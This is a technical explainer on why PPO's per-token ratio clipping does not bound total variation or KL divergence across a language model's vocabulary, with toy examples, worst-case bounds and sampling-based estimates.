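# How PPO's per-token ratio clipping leaves the rest of a language model's vocabulary unconstrained

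## What PPO clips and what a trust region promises

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a model to make well-rewarded behavior more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with tests on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO and its close relatives have since become the standard way to fine-tune large language models with rewards. PPO's central rule, clipping, removes the incentive to keep changing the probability of an action the model took once that probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%. Papers on language models regularly describe this rule as a trust region. That term comes from an older algorithm and carries a mathematical guarantee about the full range of actions open to the model, which for a language model means more than 100,000 possible next tokens.

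### Tokens, states and policies

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The prompt plus the tokens written so far make up the *state*, s. At each state the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

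Here z_y is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process from the new state. In reinforcement learning, the token is called an *action* and the set of probabilities a *policy*. According to *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025), the open-weight Qwen3 models compute 151,936 logits for every token they generate.

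Suppose a model is solving a quadratic equation, has written "First we", and can continue only with *factor*, *expand* or *guess*. Its logits are 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Because all three share a denominator, changing one logit changes all three probabilities. If *factor* gains probability, the other two together lose the same amount.

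Now suppose the current model's finished answer is correct 80% of the time after *factor*, 40% after *expand* and 10% after *guess*, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward, weighted by the three tokens' probabilities, is 0.54. The *advantage* of a token, written A, is the expected reward after choosing it minus this average, which gives +0.26 for *factor*, −0.14 for *expand* and −0.44 for *guess*.

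Real training has to estimate advantages from sampled responses. PPO usually uses a critic, a second network that predicts the reward from a given state. As *OR Else* (2026) describes, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which many recent reasoning models use, keeps PPO's clipping and changes only the advantage estimate, comparing a response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

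### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Each round of training involves two policies. The *old policy*, μ, generated the training responses. The *new policy*, π, is the model that training is updating on those responses. For any token, the *ratio* r is its new probability divided by its old probability at the same state. Suppose an update changes the toy model like this:

| Token | Old probability (μ) | New probability (π) | Ratio (r) | Advantage (A) |
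|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | +0.26 |
| expand | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.17 | −0.14 |
| guess | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.44 |

A ratio describes one token. Two other quantities describe the whole distribution. *Total variation distance* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute changes:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\pi)=\tfrac12\sum_y|\mu(y\mid s)-\pi(y\mid s)|$$

In the table that is half of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10, or 0.10. A tenth of the probability has changed hands. *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of old probability over new probability, with the old probabilities as weights:

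$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\mu(y\mid s)\log\frac{\mu(y\mid s)}{\pi(y\mid s)}$$

For the table this is about 0.045. KL grows without limit as a token's new probability approaches zero, whereas TV never exceeds 1. If *factor* rises to 0.6, *guess* falls to 0.001 and *expand* takes the rest, TV is 0.20 and KL is about 0.88. If *guess* instead falls to 0.000001, TV is still 0.20 but KL is about 2.3.

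### The clipped objective

For each sampled token, meaning the one the old policy actually drew at a state, PPO computes the ratio and the estimated advantage and adds this term to the objective that training maximizes:

$$\min\big(r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. The number ε is the *clip range*, for which Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2. What the formula does depends on the sign of the advantage, and Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, split the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model's weights, along the same line:

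| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the term | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below 1 + ε | rA | raises the token's probability |
| positive | above 1 + ε | (1 + ε)A, a constant | zero gradient |
| negative | above 1 − ε | rA | lowers the token's probability |
| negative | below 1 − ε | (1 − ε)A, a constant | zero gradient |

The token *factor* has A = +0.26 and an old probability of 0.5. Raising its new probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.6, where the term is 1.2 × 0.26 = 0.312. Above 0.6, the term stays constant. For *guess*, with A = −0.44 and an old probability of 0.2, lowering the new probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.16. Below that, the term stays at −0.352.

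PPO takes the min so that a sample can still correct a token whose probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose that updates from other samples have halved the probability of *factor*, so that r = 0.5. Clipping alone would replace this ratio with 0.8, making the term constant, so the sample would no longer push the probability back toward its old value. The min takes the smaller of the clipped 0.208 and the unclipped 0.13. The unclipped term still depends on r, so its gradient pushes the probability of *factor* up again. *The Clipping Function in PPO* (Liu, 2026) shows that the whole expression simplifies to min(rA, A + ε|A|), which limits how much each sample can raise the objective but not how much it can lower it.

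Clipping has no effect while the two policies are identical, because every ratio is then exactly 1, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes. It starts to matter as training takes further steps on the same batch of responses. In the controlled experiments in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), each round has 1,024 responses and four optimizer steps, so the last three steps begin with ratios that have already shifted. Ratios can also shift before the first step, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in a Qwen3 model.

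Even for the sampled token, clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio but doesn't bound the ratio itself. When the advantage is positive, the clipped term has the same value for every ratio from 1 + ε upward, so it provides no gradient to bring the ratio back down after it overshoots. Liu lists reasons why training tends to keep ratios moderate anyway, though it can fail to: optimization starts at r = 1, and noisy advantage estimates may push the same token up in one sample and down in another.

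### What TRPO guarantees

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced the older algorithm, TRPO. It starts from the problem of predicting how an update will change performance. In the toy example, we can predict the gain from the update in the first table using the old policy's advantages: 0.55 × 0.26 − 0.35 × 0.14 − 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.05, or five more correct answers per hundred. This prediction is right if the update changes the policy only at this state. But an update changes the network's weights, and with them the probabilities at every later state. The success rates of 80%, 40% and 10% came from the old policy finishing the answer, and the new policy may finish it differently.

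The 2015 paper puts a bound on how wrong the forecast can be. Write α for the largest TV between old and new policy at any state. Then

$$\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ L_\mu(\pi)-\frac{4A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

where η(π) is the new policy's true expected reward, L_μ(π) is the old policy's reward plus the forecast gain, A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the forecast gain is larger than the penalty, the new policy is certain to be better than the old one. (Training on language models normally sets γ to 1, where the fraction becomes infinite, and Qi and colleagues derived a separate bound for responses of finite length.)

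If the TV at every state is at most α, one can pair the two policies' random draws so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α each time. The forecast correctly accounts for the first place where they differ and goes wrong only when they differ a second time. The chance of two differences shrinks with the square of α, which is why the bound contains α². Small changes are therefore much safer than large ones. They must be small everywhere because the α in the bound is a maximum over states, and the TV at each state adds up the changes to all actions, whether or not the old policy drew them. The proof also assumes exact advantages.

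The square of TV never exceeds KL, so limiting KL at every state also limits α. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines the trust region as the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ.

In practice, TRPO is looser than its theorem. The theoretical penalty is so large that training would hardly move, so Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a fixed limit on KL divergence, which they set to 0.01 in their robot experiments. Enforcing the limit at every state was impractical, so they applied it to the average over the states the policy visited. Only their cart-pole balancing task was small enough to also test a limit on the maximum KL across states. That version learned somewhat more slowly, but they judged the two limits to have similar effects. Although the practical algorithm does not limit KL at every state, it still computes the divergence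 analytically over all actions at each visited state, so the result does not depend on which action the policy drew.

### What PPO put in its place

TRPO needs second-order optimization, which uses the curvature of the KL divergence as well as its slope, and it is incompatible with common techniques such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017) tests two substitutes that need only ordinary gradient steps. One subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the objective, which keeps every action in the calculation. The other is the clip, which drops the KL divergence.

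The PPO paper compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and an objective with neither safeguard averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. These results are good evidence that clipping prevents destructive updates on such tasks, but the paper's support for it is only experimental, since clipping has no theorem like TRPO's. The paper describes the clipped objective as a lower bound on the unclipped objective, which estimates the new policy's reward from the old policy's data. TRPO's penalty exists to correct that estimate. Once the two policies differ enough to make the estimate unreliable, a lower bound on it is little guide to the true reward.

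### The claim as made for language models

Texts on language models often overlook the difference between PPO's clip and a trust region. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed group, says that the clipping objective "restricts how drastically the updated policy distribution can diverge from the original policy". That claim is about the distribution, which is the subject of TRPO's theorem. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) is more exact about the mechanism. It describes clipping as "enforcing a per-token, ratio-based trust region", written as |r − 1| ≤ ε. Even that is too strong, because a clipped ratio can still drift outside this range. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) says only that the clip approximates a trust region.

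Critics of PPO's ratio clipping still describe it in terms of trust regions. Qi and colleagues argued in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that clipping suits large vocabularies poorly, and proposed limiting a divergence instead. Three of them then wrote in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that PPO's clipped term works by "forming a trust region to stabilize training". Becker and colleagues call the clip a crude approximation of a trust region.

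How crudely the clip approximates a trust region depends on the actions it leaves out. For Qwen3, the TV at a single state sums the changes in probability of 151,936 tokens, while the clipped term contains only the sampled token's old and new probabilities. Suppose the toy model sampled *factor*, and an update raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.55. The ratio is 1.1, well inside the clip range. If *expand* and *guess* fall proportionally to 0.27 and 0.18, the TV is 0.05 and the KL divergence is 0.005, half of TRPO's limit of 0.01. If instead *expand* rises to 0.45 and *guess* falls to one in a million, the TV is 0.20 and the KL divergence is about 2.3, more than 200 times the limit. The clipped term for *factor* is 0.286 in both cases.

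## How far unsampled tokens can move while every sampled ratio stays in range

Cutting *guess* to a probability of one in a million moved a fifth of the toy model's probability mass, while the ratio of *factor*, the sampled token, stayed at 1.1. Larger shifts are possible with the ratio still in range, and their size depends mostly on how much probability the old policy gave the sampled tokens at that state. The calculation below assumes that every sampled ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which clipping alone doesn't ensure.

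### The largest possible change at one state

For a given state, let m be the combined old probability of the distinct tokens that the old policy sampled there. If it sampled only *factor*, m is 0.5. If it sampled *factor* in one response and *expand* in another, m is 0.8. The remaining 1 − m is the *unsampled mass*. The following derivation of the largest possible TV doesn't come from a published paper. It uses only the clip range and the fact that probabilities add up to 1.

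Whatever some tokens lose, others gain, and the TV equals the total loss. A sampled token can fall only to 1 − ε times its old probability, so the sampled tokens together can lose at most εm. The unsampled tokens have no such limit, but they can't all vanish while the sampled tokens shrink, because something has to receive the probability. Suppose an unsampled token receives it. That token loses nothing, so its old probability drops out of the total loss. The loss is therefore largest when the receiver is the least likely unsampled token, b:

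$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}=(1-m)+\varepsilon m-\mu(b)$$

If instead only sampled tokens rise, they can gain at most εm in total, so the TV is at most εm. The formula always gives at least εm, because μ(b) is at most 1 − m, so it gives the maximum TV whenever at least one token is unsampled.

The TV distance is largest when an update lowers the probability of every sampled token to the clipping range's lower limit and puts the remaining probability on b, the least likely unsampled token. In the toy model with *factor* sampled, this moves *factor* from 0.5 to 0.4, *expand* from 0.3 to 0 and *guess* from 0.2 to 0.6. The ratio of *factor* is 0.8, just in range, and the TV distance is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.40. If the old policy had sampled *expand* instead, the worst update would put *expand* at 0.24, *factor* at 0 and *guess* at 0.76, for a TV distance of 0.56. A softmax never outputs exactly 0,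 but it can get arbitrarily close.

A sampled token with a positive advantage normally gains probability, so its ratio wouldn't sit at the lower limit. This only slightly reduces the largest possible TV. When the sampled ratio is 1 or more and b still gains, the largest TV is (1 − m) − μ(b), lower only by the εm that the sampled tokens no longer lose. In the toy model, even a ratio of exactly 1 allows a TV of 0.30, with *factor* staying at 0.5, *expand* falling to 0 and *guess* rising to 0.5.

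With only two actions, one of them sampled, μ(b) equals 1 − m and the formula reduces to εm. Clipping limits the whole distribution in this case because the sampled action's probability determines the other's. With one draw and three or more actions, at least two are unsampled, and clipping no longer limits the whole distribution because probability can move between them without changing the sampled action's probability.

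### The worst case for a single draw

In a large vocabulary μ(b) is tiny. Qwen3 has 151,936 tokens, so after one draw the least likely of the others can't hold more than about 0.000007. Ignoring it, and with ε = 0.2, the largest TV when the old policy drew one token of probability p is 1 − 0.8p:

| Old probability of the sampled token | Unsampled mass | Most the sampled token can lose | Largest TV |
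|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.208 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.280 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.060 | 0.760 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.920 |

If every token in the vocabulary, sampled or not, kept its ratio within the clip range, no token's probability could change by more than ε times its old value. The absolute changes would then add up to at most ε, so the total variation distance, which is half that sum, would be at most 0.1 for ε = 0.2. Every row of the table exceeds this limit.

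When the sampled token's probability is low, nearly all of the excess comes from tokens that the old policy didn't draw, but at 0.99 it comes from the sampled token itself. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is about 0.808, inside a clip range of 0.2, yet the update has moved 0.19 of the probability to other tokens. Their total rises twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.20, and this rise doesn't appear in any sampled ratio. In their opposite example, a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far out of range, although it has gained less than 0.01.

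Both examples occur because the clip range is a percentage. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed range lets each token's probability change in proportion to its old value. A token whose old probability is above 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.83 at the usual ε of 0.2, can't reach the upper limit, because its new probability would have to exceed 1. Clipping therefore never applies to such a token if its advantage is positive.

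### Clipping limits the total, not how it is divided

If every sampled ratio stays in range, the combined probability of all unsampled tokens must lie between 1 − (1 + ε)m and 1 − (1 − ε)m, where m is the old policy's total probability on the sampled tokens. Clipping does not constrain how the unsampled tokens divide that probability. With *factor* sampled, for example, *expand* and *guess* must together hold between 0.4 and 0.6, but either one can hold most of it. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore slightly overstate the point in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* when they write that under PPO's clip "the probabilities of unsampled actions remain entirely unconstrained".

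Their illustration has four actions with old probabilities 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0. After several updates, the probabilities are 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. The first action is the sampled one, and its ratio is 0.96. The TV is 0.11, and the KL divergence is about 0.145, more than ten times the limit of 0.01 that TRPO used on robots. The entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, rises from 0.422 to 0.666. These numbers are invented, so they show what clipping permits but not how often such shifts happen. The TV is also well below the 0.32 that the formula allows at this state.

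The TV is at least as large as the sampled token's own change in probability, because the other tokens' probabilities must together change by at least that amount. Li and colleagues prove the matching result for KL and a wide family of similar divergences. Among all updates that give the sampled token a certain ratio, the one with the least divergence rescales every other token's probability by the same factor. In the toy model, that update raises *factor* to 0.55 and reduces *expand* and *guess* proportionally.

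So for one sampled token with old probability p and ratio r, the TV lies between these limits, as long as b gains:

$$p\,|r-1|\ \le\ D_{\mathrm{TV}}\ \le\ 1-p\min(r,1)-\mu(b)$$

For *factor* at a ratio of 1.1, the range is 0.05 to 0.30. With the same sampled token and a vocabulary of 151,936, it is 0.05 to 0.50.

The lower limit is the divergence between the two-category distributions we get by merging all the unsampled tokens into one category. Qi and colleagues prove that this merged divergence never exceeds the true one, for both TV and KL. The two TVs are equal only if the probabilities of all the merged tokens move in the same direction, and the two KL divergences only if they all change by the same factor. The merged divergence does not count probability that moves from one unsampled token to another.

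This affects methods that turn a divergence limit into a better clip range. Li and colleagues replace the fixed range with the ratios that are possible under such a limit. For a TV limit of 0.1 and an old probability of 0.5, their formula gives ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. A ratio outside that range proves that the TV exceeds 0.1, but the TV can also exceed 0.1 when the ratio is inside it. *Factor* had a ratio of 1.1 in both updates, while the TV was 0.05 in the mild update and 0.20 in the severe one.

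### KL divergence has no maximum

The total variation (TV) distance can be large, but it is bounded. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He et al., 2019) proves that KL divergence has no finite maximum when there are three or more actions, even if the sampled action's ratio stays in range. If the sampled token's ratio stays in range but another token's probability falls from μ > 0 to zero, the KL divergence contains the term μ log(μ/0), which is infinite.

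With three or more actions, an unsampled token's probability can fall to zero at any state while the sampled token's ratio stays in range. With two actions, this is possible only if the sampled token's probability starts above 0.83 (at ε = 0.2), because it must rise to 1 without its ratio exceeding 1.2. Keeping the ratio in range therefore limits TV in the two-action case, but doesn't always limit KL.

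A language model's softmax never reaches zero, so the KL divergence can grow without bound but stays finite. In the toy model, it kept growing as the probability of *guess* shrank, while the TV stayed at 0.20.

The KL divergence grows slowly when the vanishing token was already rare. Each tenfold cut in the token's new probability adds 2.3 times its old probability to the divergence. For *guess*, with an old probability of 0.2, that is 0.46. For a token with an old probability of one in a million, it is 0.0000023, so adding 0.01 would take more than 4,000 successive tenfold cuts. The theorem is right that the divergence can grow without limit for any token with nonzero old probability, but no actual update will make it very large by erasing one rare token.

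An update can nearly erase the whole tail while the sampled ratio stays in range. Suppose a sampled token has an old probability of 0.99 and the many other tokens share the remaining 0.01. If an update divides the probability of each other token by 1,000, the sampled token's probability rises to 0.99999, and its ratio is 1.01. The TV is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is about 0.06, six times TRPO's limit. Whether this update counts as dangerous depends on the divergence one uses, and the theorem in the TRPO paper is based on TV.

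Wang and colleagues prove the same result for continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to a joint, when the policy is a Gaussian (bell curve). Suppose the old policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sampled action is 0. If the new policy has mean 0.215 (approximately) and standard deviation 0.1, its curve is much taller and narrower, but the sampled action falls on its side, at the same height as on the old curve. The ratio is then about 1, while the KL divergence is about 50. This policy has a single action dimension, so the flaw doesn't depend on having a large vocabulary.

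### How much probability goes unsampled

The TV formula makes the unsampled mass the main quantity, and more draws at the same state reduce it. A token is still unsampled after n independent draws with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. Weighting each token by its own probability gives the expected unsampled mass:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{unsampled mass after } n \text{ draws}]=\sum_y \mu(y\mid s)\,\big(1-\mu(y\mid s)\big)^n$$

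For the toy probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one draw leaves an average of 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.62 of the probability mass unsampled. This is also the chance that a second draw would give a different token. The average unsampled mass falls to 0.05 after eight draws and to about 0.007 after sixteen.

Statisticians call the total probability of the unsampled tokens the *missing mass*. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) describes it as relevant to almost any sampling from a large discrete set. The usual estimate, the Good–Turing estimator, is the share of draws whose result appeared exactly once. After a single draw that share is always 1, so the estimator is no use there. A language model doesn't need it, because it computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary. After one draw, the missing mass is 1 minus the sampled token's probability.

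Berend and Kontorovich's upper bounds on the missing mass are more useful here. For n draws from V possible outcomes, with n no larger than V, the expected missing mass is at most e^(−n/V), and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For V = 151,936 and sixteen draws, the bound is 0.9999, so the vocabulary size alone gives almost no assurance that the draws cover any of the probability.

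The probability left unsampled depends heavily on how it is spread across tokens. Suppose one token has probability 0.7. If a single other token has the remaining 0.3, sixteen draws leave about 0.001 unsampled on average. If 3,000 tokens share that 0.3 equally, each with probability 0.0001, sixteen draws leave about 0.2995 on average, so extra draws at the state barely reduce the probability that is free to move.

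Most states get fewer than sixteen draws. In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues generated 8 or 16 responses per prompt, each up to 8,000 or 16,384 tokens long. All responses to a prompt share the state right after it. But a state includes every token written so far, so once two responses differ in one token, they never share a state again, even if their later sentences are identical.

How long sampled responses stay identical depends on how often the model is unsure of the next token. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for responses sampled with added randomness. If each step has at least a probability p of departing from a fixed reference response, the share of responses that still match it after t tokens is at most (1 − p)^t. With p = 0.05, at most 8% still match after 50 tokens. Models are nearly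 certain of many tokens, so real responses don't have this minimum probability of departing at every step and can stay identical for longer.

Even a fairly long shared opening leaves most states with one draw. Suppose sixteen responses of 2,000 tokens share their first 100 tokens and then all differ. Then 101 states get sixteen draws each and about 30,000 states get one, so the single-draw table applies to nearly all of each response.

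### Where vocabulary size enters

The formula has no term for the number of tokens. Vocabulary size affects the worst case only through μ(b) and through the unsampled mass.

The effect through μ(b) is nearly complete after a handful of actions. With one draw and V actions, the least likely unsampled action can hold at most an equal share of the unsampled mass, (1 − m)/(V − 1). Equal shares therefore give the mildest worst case. With a sampled probability of 0.5 and ε = 0.2, it grows with V like this:

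| Number of actions | Smallest value the worst-case TV can have |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 151,936 | 0.60 |

If the sampled token's probability stays the same, going from two actions to ten adds 0.44 to the worst-case shift among unsampled actions. A language model's vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens adds less than 0.06 beyond that.

Any larger effect of vocabulary size must come through the unsampled mass. A large vocabulary lets a model spread its probability over thousands of tokens, which leaves more of it unsampled, but doesn't force the model to do so. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99, the worst-case TV at that state is 0.208 with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and practically the same with 1,000. How concentrated trained models are has to be measured.

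### The reply that this is an extreme case

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, restate the theorem about infinite KL but object that it concerns "only an extreme case involving a single data point". They note that training uses large batches and argue that clipping aims to limit the TV on average over many states and draws. They rely on the identity that, at any state, the TV is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy.

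In the toy model's first update, the ratios of *factor*, *expand* and *guess* were 1.10, 1.17 and 0.50. Their distances from 1, weighted by the old probabilities, are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.20. Half of that is 0.10, which matches the TV.

This does weaken the worst case. The update that put *factor* at 0.4, *expand* at 0 and *guess* at 0.6 kept the sampled ratio in range only because the old policy happened to draw *factor*. Half of the time it would have drawn one of the others, with a ratio of 0 or 3. If the same update had hit 40 such states, independently of the draws, the chance of every sampled ratio staying in range would be about one in a trillion.

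But a limit on the average gives a weaker guarantee than a limit at every state. Qi and colleagues derived bounds of both kinds for responses of finite length. In their average version, the true gain falls short of the forecast by at most 4ξ times the expected sum of the TVs along a response, where ξ is the largest possible reward. By the identity above, the forecast gain itself can't exceed 2ξ times the same sum. The bound therefore limits how much an update can hurt, but it can't be used to prove that an update helps.

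Their other version uses the largest TV over all states and can guarantee an improvement, but only for very small changes. By the same reasoning, guaranteeing an improvement for a response of T tokens requires a largest TV below 1/(T − 1). For 1,000 tokens that is about 0.001, one hundredth of the 0.1 ceiling that would hold if every token in the vocabulary stayed within the clip range.

Xie and colleagues argue that clipping fails to keep ratios in range, so they replace it with a penalty that grows with (r − 1)² and pulls back any ratio that has overshot. The objective is highest at r = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at r = 1 − ε for a negative one. But it still contains only the ratios of sampled tokens, so even if all of them reach these values exactly, the worst case at one state is at least (1 − m) − μ(b).

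The reply also depends on the draws being independent of the update. In training they aren't, because PPO computes the update from the same tokens whose ratios it then checks. An update could change the probabilities of other tokens while keeping every ratio in the batch close to 1, however large the batch.

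## What sampled tokens reveal about the whole distribution

Tokens that the old policy sampled but the update didn't use are independent of the update, so averaging a simple function of the probability ratio over enough of them measures how far the new policy has moved across the whole vocabulary. The number needed is the same for a vocabulary of three tokens as for one of 151,936.

### Total variation as an average over draws

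The identity that Xie and colleagues rely on, and that Qi and colleagues use to connect PPO's clip to the trust region, takes one line to prove. Multiply and divide each term of the TV by the token's old probability, and the sum over the vocabulary becomes an average over draws from the old policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_y\mu(y\mid s)\left|\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\mu(y\mid s)}-1\right|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[|r-1|\big]$$

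*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls |r − 1|/2 for a single token a one-sample estimate of the total variation distance.

A better-behaved average counts only the losses, which add up to the TV. *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2026) uses this form, which becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\sum_y\max\big(0,\ \mu(y\mid s)-\pi(y\mid s)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\max(0,\,1-r)\big]$$

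In the toy model's first update, only *guess* lost probability. Its old probability was 0.2 and its ratio was 0.5, so the average is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10, the same total variation distance as before.

The two averages have the same expected value but can differ greatly on a finite sample. Suppose a token's probability rises from one in a million to 0.1 and every other token loses a tenth of its probability, so the TV is 0.1. Nearly every sampled token then has a ratio of 0.9, and the average of max(0, 1 − r) is about 0.1 even in a small sample. The average of |r − 1|/2 is 0.05 unless the sample includes the rare token, which happens in about 1% of samples of 10,000 draws. If the token appears once in such a sample, its ratio of 100,000 raises the average to about 5, although TV can't exceed 1.

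When a very rare token gains probability, other tokens must lose the same amount. A token can't lose more probability than it had, so the tokens that lost probability had a combined old probability at least as large as the total variation distance (TV) between the old and new policies. If an update moves a fifth of the probability at a state, a fresh draw from the old policy there has at least a one-in-five chance of hitting a token that lost some.

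Ratios above 1 have no such limit, and they can be large even without an update. Qi and colleagues measured the mismatch between generating and training software and found that the ratios of low-probability tokens were highly volatile, while the total variation distance (TV) was much more stable.

### How many tokens the estimate needs

Because max(0, 1 − r) lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. For n independent draws, the chance that their average misses the expected value by t or more is at most

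$$2e^{-2nt^2}$$

With a failure probability of 0.05, the error is about ±0.014 for 10,000 draws and ±0.0014 for a million. The vocabulary size doesn't appear in the formula. The error is smaller when the policy has barely moved. At a mean TV of 0.01, the estimate from 10,000 independent draws has a standard error of at most 0.001.

Estimating the total variation distance (TV) from a small sample depends on knowing the probabilities. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) shows that if one can both sample from the distributions and compute their probabilities, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. *Quantum speedup of Monte Carlo methods* (2015) notes that no classical method using samples alone can estimate the TV to within 0.01 unless its sample grows almost in proportion to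 the number of outcomes. A language model computes the probability of every token it draws, so the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of its vocabulary.

The estimate is only good for averages over many states. Guaranteeing an error within ±0.1 at a single state would take about 184 draws, and most states get one. PPO tests each draw separately instead of averaging them. Counting the ratios that fall outside a range doesn't replace the average either. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), at Ant Group, discarded tokens whose probability ratio between the training and generating software fell outside a fixed range. As training went on, they discarded fewer tokens even though the average gap in log-probability kept widening.

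Tokens within one response aren't independent, since each becomes part of the next state. The mean TV over the sampled states still has the same error bound, because each token is a new random draw given its state, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality (Azuma–Hoeffding) covers such sequences. The dependence does matter when estimating the mean over all the states the old policy might have reached, because the policy tends to change by similar amounts at neighboring states.

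In their stability tests, Qi and colleagues generated eight responses to each of 64 questions. If each response had 2,000 tokens, the total would be about a million tokens, and the error for those particular states would be ±0.0013. If we treat each question as a single observation, the error for other questions is guaranteed only to be within ±0.17. The actual error is much closer to ±0.0013 if all questions have similar averages.

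### Where the average fails

After an update trains on a token, that token's ratio r no longer gives an unbiased estimate of how much the whole distribution changed. If training raised the probability of every token in a batch, max(0, 1 − r) would be 0 for all of them, however much probability other tokens had lost. Holding some responses out of the update avoids this bias, but those responses take extra compute to generate.

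Using minibatches takes less computation. In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues split each batch of 256 prompts into minibatches of 32. On the first pass, the policy trains on the other seven minibatches before it reaches the last one, so the last one's tokens are still a fresh sample. This requires all responses to a prompt to be in the same minibatch, because GRPO computes their advantages from a shared average. The ratios must also use the probabilities that the generating software recorded, because the tokens were drawn from those probabilities.

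Even an exact average wouldn't limit the change at the worst state. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this for KL in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the KL is 1 at a state that the old policy reaches with probability p and 0 everywhere else. The expected total KL along a response is p, which can be arbitrarily small, but the largest KL is still 1.

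Real training can be almost as lopsided. Qi and colleagues traced the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to updates on penalized tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, and blocking them was enough to stabilize training. At that rate, the states where they occur add at most 0.005 to the mean TV.

Li, Liu and colleagues derive several bounds on the error in the forecast gain, all of which depend on the largest divergence at any state. For a response of 4,096 tokens with a largest TV of 0.005 and a largest KL of 0.0001, the classical bound allows an error of up to 839. Their best bound allows up to 4.1, but the reward in their setting can't exceed 1, so even that bound guarantees nothing in this example.

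*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bounds the same error by multiplying the average TV at each position by the limits on the TV at all later positions. A shift at an early token therefore adds more to the bound than an equal shift near the end. Freshly sampled tokens can provide the averages in this product but not the limits.

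### Why merging tokens hides movement

Measuring the divergence directly at each state would remove the need for averaging, but storing 151,936 probabilities for every generated token takes too much memory. According to Zhou and colleagues, production inference software reports only the K most likely tokens. Training methods therefore merge tokens before computing a divergence. A *binary divergence* keeps the sampled token and merges all the others into one category. A *top-K divergence* keeps the sampled token and the K most likely tokens, and merges the rest.

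The proof that merging can only lower the TV covers any grouping. For a group of tokens C, the triangle inequality gives

$$\Big|\sum_{y\in C}\big(\mu(y)-\pi(y)\big)\Big|\ \le\ \sum_{y\in C}|\mu(y)-\pi(y)|$$

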